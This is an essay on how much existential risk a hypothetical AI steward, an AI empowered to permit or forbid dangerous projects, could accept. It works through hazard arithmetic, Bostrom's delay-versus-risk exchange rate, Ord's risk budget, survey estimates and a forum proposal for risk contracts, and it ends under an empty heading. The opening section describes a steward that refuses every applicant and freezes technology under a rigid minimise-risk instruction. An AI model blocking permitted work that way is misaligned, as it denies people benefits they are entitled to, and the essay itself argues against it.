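# Tolerable Levels of Existential Risk for a Protective AI Steward

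## The question and the arithmetic behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence outside human control. Most of the literature is about how to reduce these risks, and much less is about when to stop reducing them. Almost anything that makes people richer or healthier carries some chance of disaster, so anyone with the power to forbid dangerous activities has to decide how much risk to accept.

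Several proposals for advanced AI include an AI steward, which has the task of protecting humanity and the power to permit or forbid dangerous activities. Suppose its makers give it a single instruction, to minimise existential risk. A laboratory asks for permission to run a new kind of physics experiment, and the steward estimates a one in a trillion chance that the experiment destroys the world. The instruction gives no weight to cheap energy or any other benefit the work might bring, so the steward refuses. It refuses the next applicant on the same grounds, since nobody can show that a new technology has zero chance of causing disaster.

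Yet a steward that froze technology for good would bring about the kind of event it exists to prevent. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, gave a definition in 2013 that Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It covers premature extinction and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. Permanent stagnation fits the second part because people would go on living but never become most of what they could have become.

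*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that Bostrom's definition is wide because some events would leave survivors and still be nearly as bad as extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship, or a nuclear war that reduces humanity to subsistence for good. Greaves also points out that if a catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody living under an apparently permanent dictatorship can be certain that it is a catastrophe, because it might still fall. A ban on technology raises the same problem, since a steward could refuse everything every year and each time call the ban temporary. The definition rules out a ban that lasts forever, but it doesn't specify when a ban has to end, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

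### Annual hazard and survival

The annual hazard, h, is the probability that existential catastrophe occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. If h is the same every year, humanity survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T, which is approximately exp(−hT) when h is small. Adding up the survival probabilities for all future years gives the expected survival time, 1/h years.

| Annual hazard | Survival over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years | Expected survival |
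|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically nil | practically nil | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.005% | practically nil | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically nil | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 1 million years |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | 100 million years |

(The 37% that keeps turning up is exp(−1). Humanity's chance of reaching its own expected survival time is always a good deal worse than even.)

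The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, used the second row's figure, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, to discount future costs and benefits. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, humanity would get through a century about nine times in ten, but would have only a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. A risk that sounds bearable for a year, or even a lifetime, therefore makes extinction almost certain over a period about as long as recorded history.

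A million years is a reasonable horizon for survival, since a typical species lasts roughly that long. For a 99% chance of surviving it, the annual hazard h must equal −ln(0.99) divided by 1,000,000, or about 1 in 100 million. That is a hundred thousand times lower than the Stern Review's figure.

Published estimates usually cover a century or so, and the same formula converts them to annual hazards. If R is the risk over N years, the constant annual hazard is −ln(1 − R)/N. Dividing R by N is accurate enough when R is small, but it understates the hazard when R is large.

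Thorstad thinks that writers on existential risk don't distinguish carefully enough between the risk in one period and the cumulative risk over many. The example is Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. This seemingly tiny cut is in cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must fall to one or two in a million and stay there for ten million centuries. Thorstad adds that people alive today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but can do little about later ones. This second point is weaker for a steward that stays in charge for a very long time, because it would control the risk in one century after another. It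 is therefore reasonable to judge such a steward by the cumulative risk.

### What one project adds

A steward considers projects one at a time, and they threaten survival in two ways. Some carry a one-off risk, a probability of catastrophe that humanity incurs once, such as when it launches a new technology. Others add to the hazard in every later year, as a standing arsenal does. In both cases the damage depends on the background risk, the annual hazard humanity faces with or without the project.

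A project that carries a one-off existential risk of 1 in 1,000 reduces expected survival time by a thousandth. If the background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, expected survival is 1,000 years and the project shortens it by one year. If the background risk is 1 in a million a year, the same project shortens it by 1,000 years. The difference is greater for a lasting hazard. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year shortens expected survival from 1,000 years to 909 at the higher background risk, and from a million years to about 9,900 at the lower one.

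Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of human life saved, but they had left out all the other ways humanity might end. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people the programme saves from a plague would have their futures cut short by something else. The gain from removing a small lasting hazard is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the total risk.

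Background risk also determines when a pure minimiser would lift its ban. In a hypothetical case, a project would remove the background risk entirely but carry a one-off risk of 1 in 100 if it started today, and safety research would halve that one-off risk every century. Each year of waiting makes the project a little safer but exposes humanity to another year of background risk, so the minimiser should wait as long as the yearly fall in the one-off risk is larger than the yearly background risk. At the start, the one-off risk falls by about 7 in 100,000 a year. A background risk of 2 in 1,000 a year is already larger than that, so the minimiser should approve the project at once. If the background risk is 1 in a million a year, it should wait about 610 years, by which time the one-off risk will have fallen to roughly 1 in 7,000.

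So even a steward that cares only about survival might act immediately or wait six centuries, depending on a single estimate. If it waits, about twenty generations miss any other benefits of the project, and the instruction gives that loss no weight.

(All of this takes the hazard as constant. If it is high now but will soon fall to a lasting low level, a one-off risk taken today puts the whole of the long safe period at stake as well, and costs far more than these sums suggest.)

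### Present estimates

The firmest figure is for the risk from natural causes. In a Future of Life Institute podcast on his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes had carried a risk of 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Even at 1 in 1,000, it would have been only 14%. Ord therefore treats 1 in 1,000 per century as an upper limit. His own order-of-magnitude estimate is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes.

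The record can't be used to estimate dangers that people have only recently created. Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 in total, with AI the largest part. One in six per century is about 1.8 in 1,000 a year, or about 1,800 times the natural level.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, the median is about 4 in 1,000 a year. The middle half of the answers, from 14% to 50%, corresponds to about 2 to 9 in 1,000 a year.

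That conversion is rough for two reasons. First, disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe, as several respondents pointed out. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought a future in which humans had lost control might still be good. Second, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across the decades. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. If the whole 25% risk fell within a single decade around that date, it would be nearly 3% a year during that decade and close to zero afterwards.

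Other forecasters are much less worried. A forecasting tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022 brought together specialists on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. These figures cover only extinction, so they should be somewhat lower than Ord's anyway.

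| Estimate | As stated | Annual hazard, if constant | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural causes | 1 in 10,000 per century | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 1% by 2100 (extinction only) | 0.13 in 1,000 | 7,800 years |
| Median specialist, 2022 | 6% by 2100 (extinction only) | 0.8 in 1,000 | 1,300 years |
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 per century | 1.8 in 1,000 | 550 years |
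| Median summit respondent, 2026 | 25% before 2100 (includes disempowerment) | 4 in 1,000 | 260 years |

These estimates are judgements, except for the natural rate, which is based on a long record. Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as objective and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For the total, that means a range of 1 in 18 to 1 in 2 per century. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even this surprisingly confident and suspected that uncertainty of orders of magnitude remains reasonable after years of study.

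Survey results depend a good deal on who answers. Most people who go to a summit on existential risk have already concluded that the risk is large, and one critic of the 2026 survey guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The 2022 tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

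How the question is asked can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events. Nobody has shown that specialists' answers would shift as much, though a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's online discussion asked for that to be tested.

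At the far low end, one analyst puts the chance of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, less than a millionth of the annual equivalent of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause. Some critics would rather not use such numbers at all, and one essay is titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But a steward cannot avoid judging the background risk, because every permission and every refusal implies some view of it, whether or not anyone writes it down.

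Even if people agreed on an estimate of the risk, they would still have to decide how much to accept, and there are four main answers. The first is based on the size of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, and allows only about one part in a billion of added risk for each year of delay avoided. The second, Ord's, sets a risk budget, which is a maximum total probability of catastrophe over humanity's whole future, and deducts the risk of each act from it. The third follows the regulators of nuclear power and aviation, who set a risk ceiling and forbid whatever exceeds it. The fourth weighs the danger against the benefits of progress to people now alive, and its most permissive form allows a 97% chance that all of them die.

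## The argument that safety outweighs speed

The figure of one part in a billion comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper that begins by arguing for haste. Stars are burning with nobody using their energy, the paper observes, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Each year that humanity delays settling space, the value of the lives those people would have had is therefore lost.

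### What a delay costs

To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. On one estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds at once and the supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay prevents 10^38 lives, which is 10^36 a year, or about 10^29 a second in Bostrom's rounding.

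Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. If an average star supports ten billion people, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second, or about 10^21 a year. The exact figure matters little to his argument, as long as it is huge.

The argument assumes that these lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts for as much in the far future as it does now. It doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who cares more about friendship, knowledge or good character than about pleasure reaches the same conclusion, as long as more of these things is better.

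Safety outweighs speed because a catastrophe before space settlement would destroy all the future value, while a delay would destroy only a little. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would still do more good than almost any charity, but galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that anyone can realistically affect last for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians can simplify their theory to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

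### The price of a year

Taken literally, that maxim is the same instruction that led the steward to refuse every applicant. The comparison behind it is less absolute, because it allows some risk to be traded for time. If one percentage point of risk is worth 10 million years of delay, then one year of delay is worth 0.01 / 10,000,000, or a 1 in a billion risk.

The same figure follows from a simple model. If a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for T years, until the stars run down, then starting d years late loses d/T of the total. An added probability of catastrophe, ε, loses a fraction ε on average. The two losses are equal when ε = d/T, and Bostrom's 10 million years corresponds to a T of one billion years. Since he writes "over" 10 million, and galaxies last for several billion years, avoiding a year of delay justifies at most a 1 in a billion added risk of catastrophe.

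*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) provides a way to check this by measuring a different loss. The accelerating expansion of space carries galaxies permanently out of reach. The region humanity could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to 1 in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. The share is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

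Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of reaching the launch date by 1 part in 5 billion. At that rate one percentage point of risk is worth 50 million years. Bostrom's loss is starlight that shines unused and Ord's is galaxies that slip away, so a cautious steward could add them together, but the sum is still only 1.2 in a billion. (Ord's figure depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion turns out not to accelerate, the loss of galaxies could be smaller.)

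At Bostrom's rate, a project that would bring progress and the settlement of space forward by ten years may add at most 1 in 100 million to the probability of existential catastrophe. At Ord's rate, the limit is 1 in 500 million. If Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in a million a year, is right, humanity runs a risk of 1 in 100 million from natural causes about every four days. The physics experiment with a one in a trillion chance of destroying the world would now be permitted at Bostrom's rate, as long as it brought settlement forward by at least nine hours.

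The steward would be stricter than that suggests. Almost the only thing that counts in a project's favour is how much sooner it brings settlement. Even if all future people are biological, 10^21 lives a year for a billion years comes to 10^30 lives. A medical treatment that saved a million people without bringing settlement any closer would therefore justify an added risk of only 1 in 10^24.

The calculation also includes only the loss from delay, not the risk of waiting. If humanity waited 10 million years on Earth, at a natural extinction risk of 1 in a million a year, its chance of surviving would be about 1 in 22,000. If settling space would remove that risk, each year of waiting adds a 1 in a million chance of extinction, which is a thousand times worse than the loss from wasted starlight. On this view, most of the case for hurrying is that it can be safer than waiting.

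### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom restated his conclusion in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Its rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting for the good of everyone.

In the paper's sense, humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A steward that followed maxipok therefore could not permanently ban new technology.

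A steward that follows Maxipok could ban technology for a million years if humanity was sure to survive the ban and resume progress afterwards, because Maxipok gives no weight to a delay that ends. Under the exchange rate between delay and risk, however, a million-year delay is as bad as an added 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe.

In practice, the larger worry is that a temporary ban might never end. If a steward imposes a century-long ban and there is a 1% chance that nobody ever lifts it, the ban adds one percentage point of existential risk. The century of waste is equivalent to a risk of only 1 in 10 million, a hundred thousand times less. So the ban is a good idea only if it removes more than one percentage point of risk from other sources, and a steward that ignored the risk from its own bans would badly misjudge whether to impose them.

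### If the future is short

All these figures assume that a successful humanity lasts for about a billion years. Thorstad's point about background risk is most damaging here. If the annual extinction risk stays at the Stern Review's 1 in 1,000 forever, whether or not people settle other stars, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and a one-year delay loses a thousandth of that time. In general, the highest risk worth accepting to avoid a year of delay is about one divided by the expected length of the future in years.

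| Expected length of the future | Highest added risk to avoid one year of delay | Highest added risk to avoid ten years of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many future people. Bostrom's scenario of a billion people on Earth for a billion years comes to 10^16 future lives. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, Thorstad finds that the expected number falls to about 4 billion, and even with a 1% risk, to about 100 billion. He adds that such scenarios are based on how many people a region could hold, while demographers try to predict how many will be born. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project no more than 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles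 at 1.66 births per woman, even with no risk of extinction.

A smaller population doesn't by itself change the exchange rate between delay and risk, because halving the number of people at every future date halves both the loss from a delay and the loss from a catastrophe. But it does make the present matter more. If only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, the 8 billion alive today make up between a fifth and three tenths of all present and future people, and a treatment that saves a million of them is a meaningful benefit.

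Thorstad also tries a much more optimistic model, by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts spreading through space within a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health only if the later annual risk of extinction is below 1.35 in 10,000. Thorstad then supposes that each new colony takes a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, which lowers the threshold to 1.45 in 100,000. The median superforecaster's estimate for this century works out at about 1.3 in 10,000 a year, which is just below the first threshold but about nine times the second.

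Thorstad allows that the case for astronomical stakes survives if risk is high now but will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, that the case needs only a modest probability of such a fall. If there is a 1% chance of a future that lasts a billion years and a 99% chance of one that lasts a thousand, the expected length is still about 10 million years. Avoiding a year's delay would then justify adding at most a 1 in 10 million chance of existential catastrophe. That limit is ten thousand times stricter than if the danger were sure to persist, though a hundred times more permissive than Bostrom's.

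The reply seems right, since few people could justify being 99.9% sure that risk will never fall. But it makes nearly the whole result depend on one unlikely future, and some philosophers reject expected-value reasoning when it depends on small probabilities of enormous payoffs. That objection is fairly weak when the probability is 1%, but it would be hard to dismiss at one in a trillion.

### Catastrophes with survivors

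Bostrom treats extinction as a special case because it ends humanity's future, whereas people can rebuild after a lesser disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether people would rebuild. They grant that future lives count as much as present ones and that most lives lie far in the future, but ask what standard economic models of fertility predict after a catastrophe that kills, say, half of humanity.

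If a disaster kills half the population, the long-run effect depends on why people have children. If cultural norms fix the size of families, survivors have as many children each as they would have had anyway, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. In a Malthusian model, where land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and raise larger families until the population returns to its old ceiling. In the Barro-Becker model, where parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money, survivors may have more or fewer children, because a shortage of workers raises incomes but also raises the wages that parents give up when they look after children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people lead to an even larger proportional loss in the long run.

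One of their examples, which doesn't need a calibration, is a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half of the buildings and machines. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages and the number of children people choose to have don't change. Humanity stays half as large as it would have been. The war therefore eliminates half of all present lives and half of all future ones, which makes it exactly as bad as extinction for each present life lost.

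None of this makes extinction less bad. It also fits poorly with Bostrom's own picture, in which people multiply until they fill the available space and energy. That picture is close to the Malthusian model, in which populations do recover. Nobody knows which model applies over millions of years, and fertility is now below replacement in most rich and middle-income countries, which Malthusians would not have expected.

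A steward could count permanent partial losses towards the same risk limit as existential catastrophes, weighted by their size. If a project that saves ten years carries a 2 in 100 million chance of a war that permanently halves humanity, it uses up its whole allowance of 1 in 100 million, even though humanity would survive the war. Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, might allow the project without question, because a permanently smaller civilisation need not count as such a catastrophe.

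### Futures that are only somewhat worse

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against maxipok. In its main example, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation permanently less diverse and more authoritarian, and so 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if a full-value future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

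Bostrom defends the focus on existential risk by suggesting that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. A civilisation that gets through the dangerous period in reasonable shape would keep improving until it was nearly as good as possible. If so, a 5% loss would not last, and the only thing worth changing is the chance of ending up in the good group.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that civilisations converge in this way. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up space, some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything short of extinction fade over a long enough period. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly and check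 later copies against stored backups. They think some lasting lock-in of values or institutions is at least as likely this century as extinction.

A commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, replies that most lasting departures from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such losses count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them already falls under maxipok. The commenter concedes that a universe split evenly between good and indifferent civilisations would be an exception. The reply answers many of the cases against maxipok, but not a loss of 5%, which isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

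Here the exchange rate works better than the maxim because it compares amounts of value and so can be applied to any permanent loss. A permanent 5% loss is as bad as a 50-million-year delay, or five percentage points of existential risk. An AI steward with the power to forbid would be much like the world government in the example. If its supervision made the future permanently 5% worse, it would have to cut existential risk by roughly five percentage points just to offset the loss, and an instruction to minimise risk would never prompt it to check whether it had.

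### If only some people count

The argument so far counts the lives of possible future people, which philosophers call an impersonal view. In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which it is no loss if possible people never come to exist. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by an average of about 40 years. He places that harm on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction becomes one very important aim among others.

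The limit of 1 in 100 million for ten years of progress looks extremely strict by this standard. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size amounts to 60 deaths on average. Getting better medicine ten years earlier would save far more lives.

Bostrom adds that people now alive might live long enough to share in the settlement of space if new technology halts ageing, and he thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who holds a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of moving too slowly, a trade-off that Bostrom quantified in 2026. A total utilitarian, he writes, should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

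## A risk budget for the whole future

Bostrom's exchange rate applies to one project at a time, whereas Ord starts with the total risk. In *The Precipice* he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which he describes as a non-renewable resource that humanity must divide carefully among future generations.

Ord's goal is existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". To reach it, humanity has to escape the immediate dangers and then build lasting safeguards. It doesn't have to eliminate all risk, which Ord thinks is impossible and may well backfire if attempted. A steward following his rule could therefore approve some dangerous projects, but it would have to watch the sum of all the risks humanity will ever run.

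### A total that stays small

Ord considers a case in which humanity cuts existential risk to 1% per century and holds it there. Catastrophe would then come after 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time humanity has already survived.

Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

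(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%,

however many centuries pass. The reason is that the risks form a geometric series, which adds up to 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%. (The true total is 9.54%, because a catastrophe can happen only once.) More generally, if the first century's risk is r and the risk falls by a fraction d each century, the risks add up to r/d.

The speed of the fall matters as much as the starting point:

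| Risk in successive centuries | Survival over 100 centuries | Survival over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for ever | 37% | practically nil |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, … | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 17% | 17% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% |

The third row shows that a falling risk isn't always enough. Those risks keep shrinking forever, but their sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. It is very distant, though, so a steward that cared about the next billion years might find these risks acceptable.

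The last two rows start from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. Reducing the risk by a tenth each century works well from a 1% start, but from 1 in 6 it leaves only a 17% chance of survival. Any schedule that starts at 1 in 6 uses up about 17 percentage points in its first century, so a steward with a total budget of 10% would exceed it before approving anything, and would first have to reduce the existing risk.

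Ord doesn't present the 10% in his example as the right size for the budget. Under his schedule, about 65% of the total goes to the first ten centuries, and the first century may run a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. By the 45th century, the allowance has fallen below Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes, which is 1 in 10,000 per century. From then on, supervolcanoes alone would exceed the budget, even if the steward refused every project put to it. So humanity would have about 4,400 years to learn how to prevent the worst eruptions or survive them.

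Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, points out that risk needn't keep falling if it starts low enough. If the stars last a trillion more years and the annual risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion, the total risk is about 1%. By the same arithmetic, a 1% budget for a billion years allows an annual risk of 1 in 100 billion.

Aird's rate is a hundred million times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural hazard. Meeting it from the start would require dealing with supervolcanoes immediately, which makes it much harder to meet than Ord's schedule. It also needs an end date, because any constant hazard eventually uses up any budget. Ord's schedule needs no end date, but the risk has to keep falling. He thinks this is easier than it sounds because better institutions go on protecting later centuries.

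### Permits to endanger the world

Setting a total risk budget leaves open which projects should get a share of it. If a steward approved applicants in the order they arrived, the first few could use up a century's allowance on trivial projects. One answer is to let people trade shares of the budget.

*Risk Contracts* (SquirrelInHell, 2016), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 September 2016, proposed such a market four years before Ord's book. The market would work like carbon permits. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough risk budget from other people. SquirrelInHell wrote the post in about 35 minutes and called it a crackpot idea in the subtitle.

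The post gives sample rules for an agent, such as an AI, that holds a budget:

- It starts with a 5 in 10^12 chance of destroying the world, and must do everything in its power to keep the balance from going below zero.
- It subtracts the probability that each of its actions will destroy the world, and treats closely correlated actions as a set.
- Before it transfers budget to another agent, it pays for the chance that the other agent will break the contract. If it can't afford that, it must refuse.
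- It counts any breach of a contract as if the world had ended.
- When it creates a new intelligent agent, it must give that agent some of its own budget, on the same terms.

A steward with a risk budget of 5 in 10^12 could approve the one-in-a-trillion physics experiment five times. After that, it could approve nothing that carried any risk.

The rule about breaches is the strictest. If an AI builds a successor and sees a one in a billion chance that the successor will ignore its contract, it must count that whole chance against its risk budget. That is 200 times the entire budget, so the AI may build only successors that it is almost completely sure will follow the contract.

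In the comments, SquirrelInHell suggests distributing the initial budgets to humans, for example 10^-15 to each person alive in 2016. There were about 7.4 billion people, so humanity would have started with a total budget of about 7 in a million, roughly equal to seven years of natural risk on Ord's estimate. An AI with a budget of 5 in 10^12 would need the shares of 5,000 people.

Ord's budget counts existential risk from every source, while an agent under one of these risk contracts deducts only the risks of its own actions and gets no credit for dangers it removes. Suppose a project would end the threat from supervolcanoes but carried a one-off existential risk of 1 in 100 billion. An AI allowed a risk of only 5 in 10^12 would have to refuse it. Yet if supervolcanoes pose an existential risk of 1 in a million a year, the project would remove more risk than it added within about five minutes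 of taking effect. A steward should therefore deduct the net change in existential risk, or it may leave people exposed to dangers it didn't cause.

### The cost of a chain of AIs

SquirrelInHell uses a simple model to work out what happens if every AI must fund its successors. The assumptions are that one unit of safety work halves the chance that a new AI goes wrong, and that each AI builds one successor in a chain that may continue indefinitely. Every AI in the chain faces the same problem, so each passes on the same fraction of its budget.

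Suppose the fraction is a half, and that an AI would certainly go wrong if nobody did any safety work on it. The first AI has a risk budget of 5 in 10^12 and sets aside half of it for the risk that its successor goes wrong. Each unit of safety work halves that risk, so 39 units bring it below 2.5 in 10^12. The successor's budget is half as large, so it needs 40 units for the next AI, and the number rises by one with each AI after that.

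The total for n generations is 38n + n(n + 1)/2 units. Ten generations need 435 units, a hundred need 8,850 and a thousand need 538,500. In long chains the squared term dominates, so doubling the number of generations roughly quadruples the work.

This follows more from the constant fraction than from the endless chain. The allowances could shrink more slowly, in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and still add up to a finite total. A thousand generations would then need roughly 56,000 units, about a tenth as many. Each AI would only have to know its place in the line.

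The model also assumes that every AI's safety work starts from nothing. Ord is more hopeful about the same problem because he thinks constant effort might reduce risk over time if what one generation learns or builds keeps helping the next. If safety methods carried over from one AI to its successor, the work might not grow at all.

### Where the number comes from

The most substantial criticism among the post's 34 comments starts with the carbon comparison, doubting that anyone can measure a one in a trillion chance of destroying the world as easily as people measure carbon emissions, or at all. SquirrelInHell replies that an upper bound is enough. As the author understands it, rocket engineers calculate failure rates to decide how many spare components to fit. An AI's designers could choose the number of safeguards the same way.

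Another commenter worries that once such estimates have a price, people will take more of the risks that the estimates leave out. This often happens when people price risk with a model, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed despite its prize-winning formulas. A steward would have the same problem with applicants who learned how it calculated risk.

Even with perfect measurement, somebody has to choose the size of the budget. SquirrelInHell says that humans choose it and give it to the AI. The critic asks how the humans chose it. Presumably they weighed the downsides against the benefits, in which case the AI could do the same and take a risk whenever the benefits are larger. A fixed budget would only make the AI more cautious or more reckless than it should be.

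SquirrelInHell concedes that the number is arbitrary but defends the budget as a way to coordinate. Many people might each think a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world is reasonable in return for a huge personal gain. If a thousand of them each took that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%.

That is a good reason to limit what many independent agents can do, but it has less force for a single steward, which sees every application and can add up the risks itself. Its makers might still want a fixed total if they didn't trust it to estimate benefits. An AI that overrated the value of new technology could justify almost any risk under a cost-benefit rule, but a budget would eventually stop it.

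### Seven pulls of the trigger

The critic next objects to subtracting each risk from the budget. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and spins the cylinder before every pull, so that each pull carries a 1 in 6 chance of death. A player who starts with a budget of 1 and subtracts 1/6 each time may play only six times. Seven pulls would add up to a risk of 7/6, or 117%, which is impossible for a probability. The chance of surviving all seven is actually (5/6)^7, or 28%, so the risk of death is 72%.

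A player can also manipulate the rule by describing the seven pulls as a single event, which counts as 72% and stays within the budget. The pulls exceed the budget if they are described separately.

SquirrelInHell answers that the error from adding probabilities is negligible when they are small, which is right for the budget in the post. A sum of 5 in 10^12 overstates the true total risk by about one part in 400 billion. But Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is one in six, the same as one round of Russian roulette, and a steward can't ignore the error at that level.

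To correct this, the steward should deduct −ln(1 − p) for an act with risk p, because chances of survival multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The deduction is then 0.182 for each pull and 1.28 for seven. It is also 1.28 for a single event with a 72% risk, so the grouping of the pulls no longer matters. To cap the total risk at P, the steward starts with a budget of −ln(1 − P), which is 0.105 for a cap of 10%. The deduction for an act that is certain to destroy the world is infinite.

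The same budget can include continuing dangers, since T years at an annual hazard h add a risk of about hT. A century at Ord's estimated rate of natural existential risk adds 0.0001, which the steward can subtract from the budget along with the risks of the projects it approves.

Correlated risks need more care. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new type of reactor can destroy the world, and that if it can, the first one built will do so. Ten such reactors carry a total risk of 1%, because if the first doesn't destroy the world, the others won't either. The logarithm gives the right answer only if the steward recalculates each p given what has already happened. The first reactor then uses some of the risk budget, and the other nine use none.

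### Whether survival refills the budget

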